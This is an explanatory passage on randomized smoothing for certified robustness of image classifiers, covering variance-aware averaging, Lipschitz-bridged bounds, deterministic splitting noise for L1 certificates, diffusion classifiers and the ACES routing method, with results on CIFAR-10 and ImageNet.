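A base network whose scores change slowly with the input gives similar scores to different noisy copies. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L², so when L is small, a small sample is enough to estimate the average score. Converting each score to a vote before averaging can remove this advantage. A score that stays close to one half has almost no variance, but its vote can switch between 0 and 1 and have the largest variance possible.

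Delattre and colleagues average the scores and use the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin of error depends on the sample variance. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the margin is 0.021 at a variance of 0.25 and 0.006 at a variance of 0.01. The method needs no Lipschitz constant because it measures the variance directly.

Softmax, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, has low variance but brings the classes closer together, which shortens the radius. Voting keeps the classes as far apart as possible but has the highest variance. The method tries both, along with an intermediate rule called sparsemax, at 50 temperatures on a first batch of noisy copies. It keeps the combination with the longest estimated radius and certifies with a fresh batch.

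Delattre and colleagues applied this to Carlini and colleagues' denoised smoothing system. Certified accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.25 to 1.0, and by 0 to 2.3 points on ImageNet at radii from 0.5 to 3.0. The extra computing time was negligible on CIFAR-10 and about 9% on ImageNet.

However, choosing the scoring rule separately for each image invalidates the certificate, just as choosing σ that way does, because the altered image may get a different rule. Using validation images to choose one rule for all images would restore the guarantee, perhaps with smaller gains.

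### When the constant is only an estimate

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, carries the ramp argument over to the inverse normal scale. Its theorem assumes that the base network's score lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L. Within a ball around x, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ then changes no faster than the largest value, over all points x′ in the ball, of

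$$\frac{L\left(\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)\right)}{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\right)}, \qquad b - a = \frac{1}{L\sigma}.$$

Here a and b are the two ends of the ramp, measured from x′ in units of σ. The ramp is positioned so that its average under the noise equals p(x′). As L grows, the ramp approaches a step and the bound rises to 1/σ, the usual value for smoothing.

For example, at σ = 0.12 the usual limit is 8.3. With L = 4, the expression is 7.0 where p is 0.5 and 7.5 where p is 0.99, so the possible gain shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

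The experiments use unproved estimates of the Lipschitz constant L. The researchers searched for steep places near each image by gradient ascent, which can miss steeper ones, and underestimating L makes the radius too large. They also evaluated the expression only at the image, although the theorem requires its largest value over the ball. Finally, L must hold wherever the noisy copies fall. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.12 lies about 6.7 from the original, but the searches behind their published estimates covered distances only up to 0.15.

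*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* states that local estimates can't be used for certification and presents the resulting accuracy curve as an approximation. The curve is closer to accuracy under attack than the usual certified accuracy is, which suggests that the gap between those two accuracies comes partly from ignoring the network's smoothness. Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing has a similar weakness because it also relies on how the network behaves near the clean image.

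A valid certificate of this kind needs a proven Lipschitz constant, such as the product of upper bounds for the layers. The table compares the two for the Lipschitz network LiResNet and an ordinary 110-layer network.

| Network | Noise in training | Local estimate | Product of layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | None | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | None | 235 | 23 billion |
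| ResNet-110 | σ = 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

For LiResNet trained with noise, it looks possible to prove a small gain. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the expression equals 7.7 at p = 0.5, which is 7% to 8% below the usual limit of 1/σ ≈ 8.3. For the ordinary network, Lσ is so large that the theorem adds nothing to smoothing.

The same paper also improves the statistics without needing a Lipschitz constant or losing the guarantee. Using both $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the radius formula normally means dividing α among all the classes, or 1,000 ways on ImageNet. The paper's method instead uses a first batch of votes to sort the classes into groups, with the top class and the runner-up on their own and most of the rest together. It then uses fresh votes to bound each group's total probability. Since no class can be more likely than its whole group, α only has to be divided three to five ways.

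### Smoothing without random sampling

If the noise can take only a manageable number of values, a certifier can run the network with each one and count the votes exactly. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) made this practical for L1 changes, which are measured by their total absolute size.

Their noise works by splitting. Each colour value gets a random threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise. The threshold divides the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the midpoint of the part that contains the value replaces it. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, every value up to 0.6 becomes 0.3 and every higher value becomes 0.8. A threshold of 1 or more turns every value into 0.5, which erases it. (For λ below one half, the method splits the range at several points.)

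An original value and its altered version give different results only if the threshold falls between them, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$. The probability that the two noisy images differ anywhere is at most the sum of these, $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. No class's share of the votes can change by more than that, so the certified L1 radius is $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$.

Adding up the probabilities doesn't require the thresholds to be independent. Levine and Feizi can therefore set all of them with one random number, plus a fixed offset for each colour value, stored with the classifier. In an 8-bit image, that number can take only about 510λ values. At the strongest noise they tested, trying them all took about 3,100 runs of the network and 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The earlier method, with 100,000 random copies, took 13.44 seconds.

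It also certified more images. These are the best CIFAR-10 results, in percent, over all noise levels and both ways of training:

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, additive noise | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Every setting, splitting noise | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

Most of the gain comes from counting votes exactly at moderate noise levels, and from the splitting itself at high levels. Splitting helps at high noise because the network only has to learn that 0.5 can mean a missing value, whereas additive noise spreads uninformative values over a wide range.

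These certificates are deterministic and work with any base classifier, but they cover only images stored at 8-bit precision. They also give little protection in other norms. An L1 radius of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.07.

Sharing one random number across pixels fails for additive noise. Adding the same number to two pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so the noise doesn't affect a classifier that checks whether one pixel exceeds the other by 0.4. With independent noise for each pixel, the number of possible noise settings grows exponentially with the size of the image. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 method for L2 changes that has this problem. It has to shrink the image with Lipschitz-bounded layers before smoothing, and its creators doubted that it would scale to ImageNet.

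Exact counting is also feasible when an attacker can corrupt only part of the data. If the attacker can cover one patch of an image, each base classification can use a different part of the image, so the patch affects a limited number of votes. The same idea works against tampering with training data. Exact calculation can also replace sampling for some simple classifiers, including nearest-neighbour and linear models. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends the splitting method to distances that sum $|\delta_i|^p$ for p below 1. Levine and Feizi left the other norms open.

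### Diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues showed that a diffusion classifier, which picks the class that makes the image easiest to denoise, already involves smoothing, because each class's score is an average over Gaussian noise of many strengths. If h is the denoised image, the squared error is

$$\|h - x\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|x\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot x.$$

The middle term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The other terms depend on averages of h over the noise, and these averages can change only slowly with x because pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

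This gives a proved Lipschitz constant that depends on the noise strengths and how the score weights them, but not on the network's weights. The certificate still holds only with high probability, because the program estimates the scores by sampling. Like other global bounds, it also assumes that the scores change at the fastest possible rate all the way to the decision boundary, so its radii can't exceed 0.39.

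Ordinary smoothing avoids that assumption, but it needs a base classifier that works on noisy images. Chen and colleagues derived a lower bound on the log-probability that the diffusion model gives a noisy image under each class, and built a classifier that picks the class with the highest bound. If this bound is loose, the classifier may be less accurate, but its certificates remain valid because smoothing's guarantee holds for any base classifier. The combination certifies images at radii the Lipschitz constant alone can't reach. On CIFAR-10 it also beat DensePure, the best earlier smoothing method in their comparison, by 4.1 to 6.1 points at radii from 0.25 to 0.75.

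The drawback is the amount of computation, since each vote requires testing the image against every class. Chen and colleagues reduced this by using the same noisy samples for all classes and dropping unlikely classes early. These changes made the method 10 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times faster on ImageNet.

### Routing between two models

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy even on images that it can't certify. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents ACES, which avoids some of this loss by sending those images to an ordinary, more accurate model. A selector measures how evenly the smoothed model's base network spreads its probability over the classes. If one class dominates, ACES uses the smoothed model's prediction. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary model's.

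An attacker could try to change which model handles an image instead of changing the prediction directly, so ACES smooths and certifies the selector too. The final radius is the smaller of the selector's and the smoothed model's, and each test uses half of α. Images sent to the ordinary model get no certificate. If the selector's vote is too close to decide, ACES returns a prediction only when both models predict the same class.

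The selector's threshold controls the trade-off, and changing it requires no retraining. The table shows results on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, in percent.

| Threshold | Sent to the smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model only) | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
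| 1 (smoothed model only) | 100 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

At a threshold of 0.3, clean accuracy is 11.6 points higher than with the smoothed model alone, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is only 3 points lower. At 0.1, clean accuracy is close to the ordinary model's, but more than half the images get no certificate. The system should therefore tell users which answers are certified. Zargarbashi and colleagues also choose between two methods for each image, using a proxy certificate with smoothing as a fallback, but their guarantee is only marginal.

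A better smoothed model can help more than routing. At radius 1.0, Carlini and colleagues' denoised system has a clean accuracy of 77.1% and certifies 54.3%, beating ACES with a threshold of 0.2 on both measures. But ACES used a much smaller network for smoothing, and its selector could also route images between a denoised system and an ordinary model.
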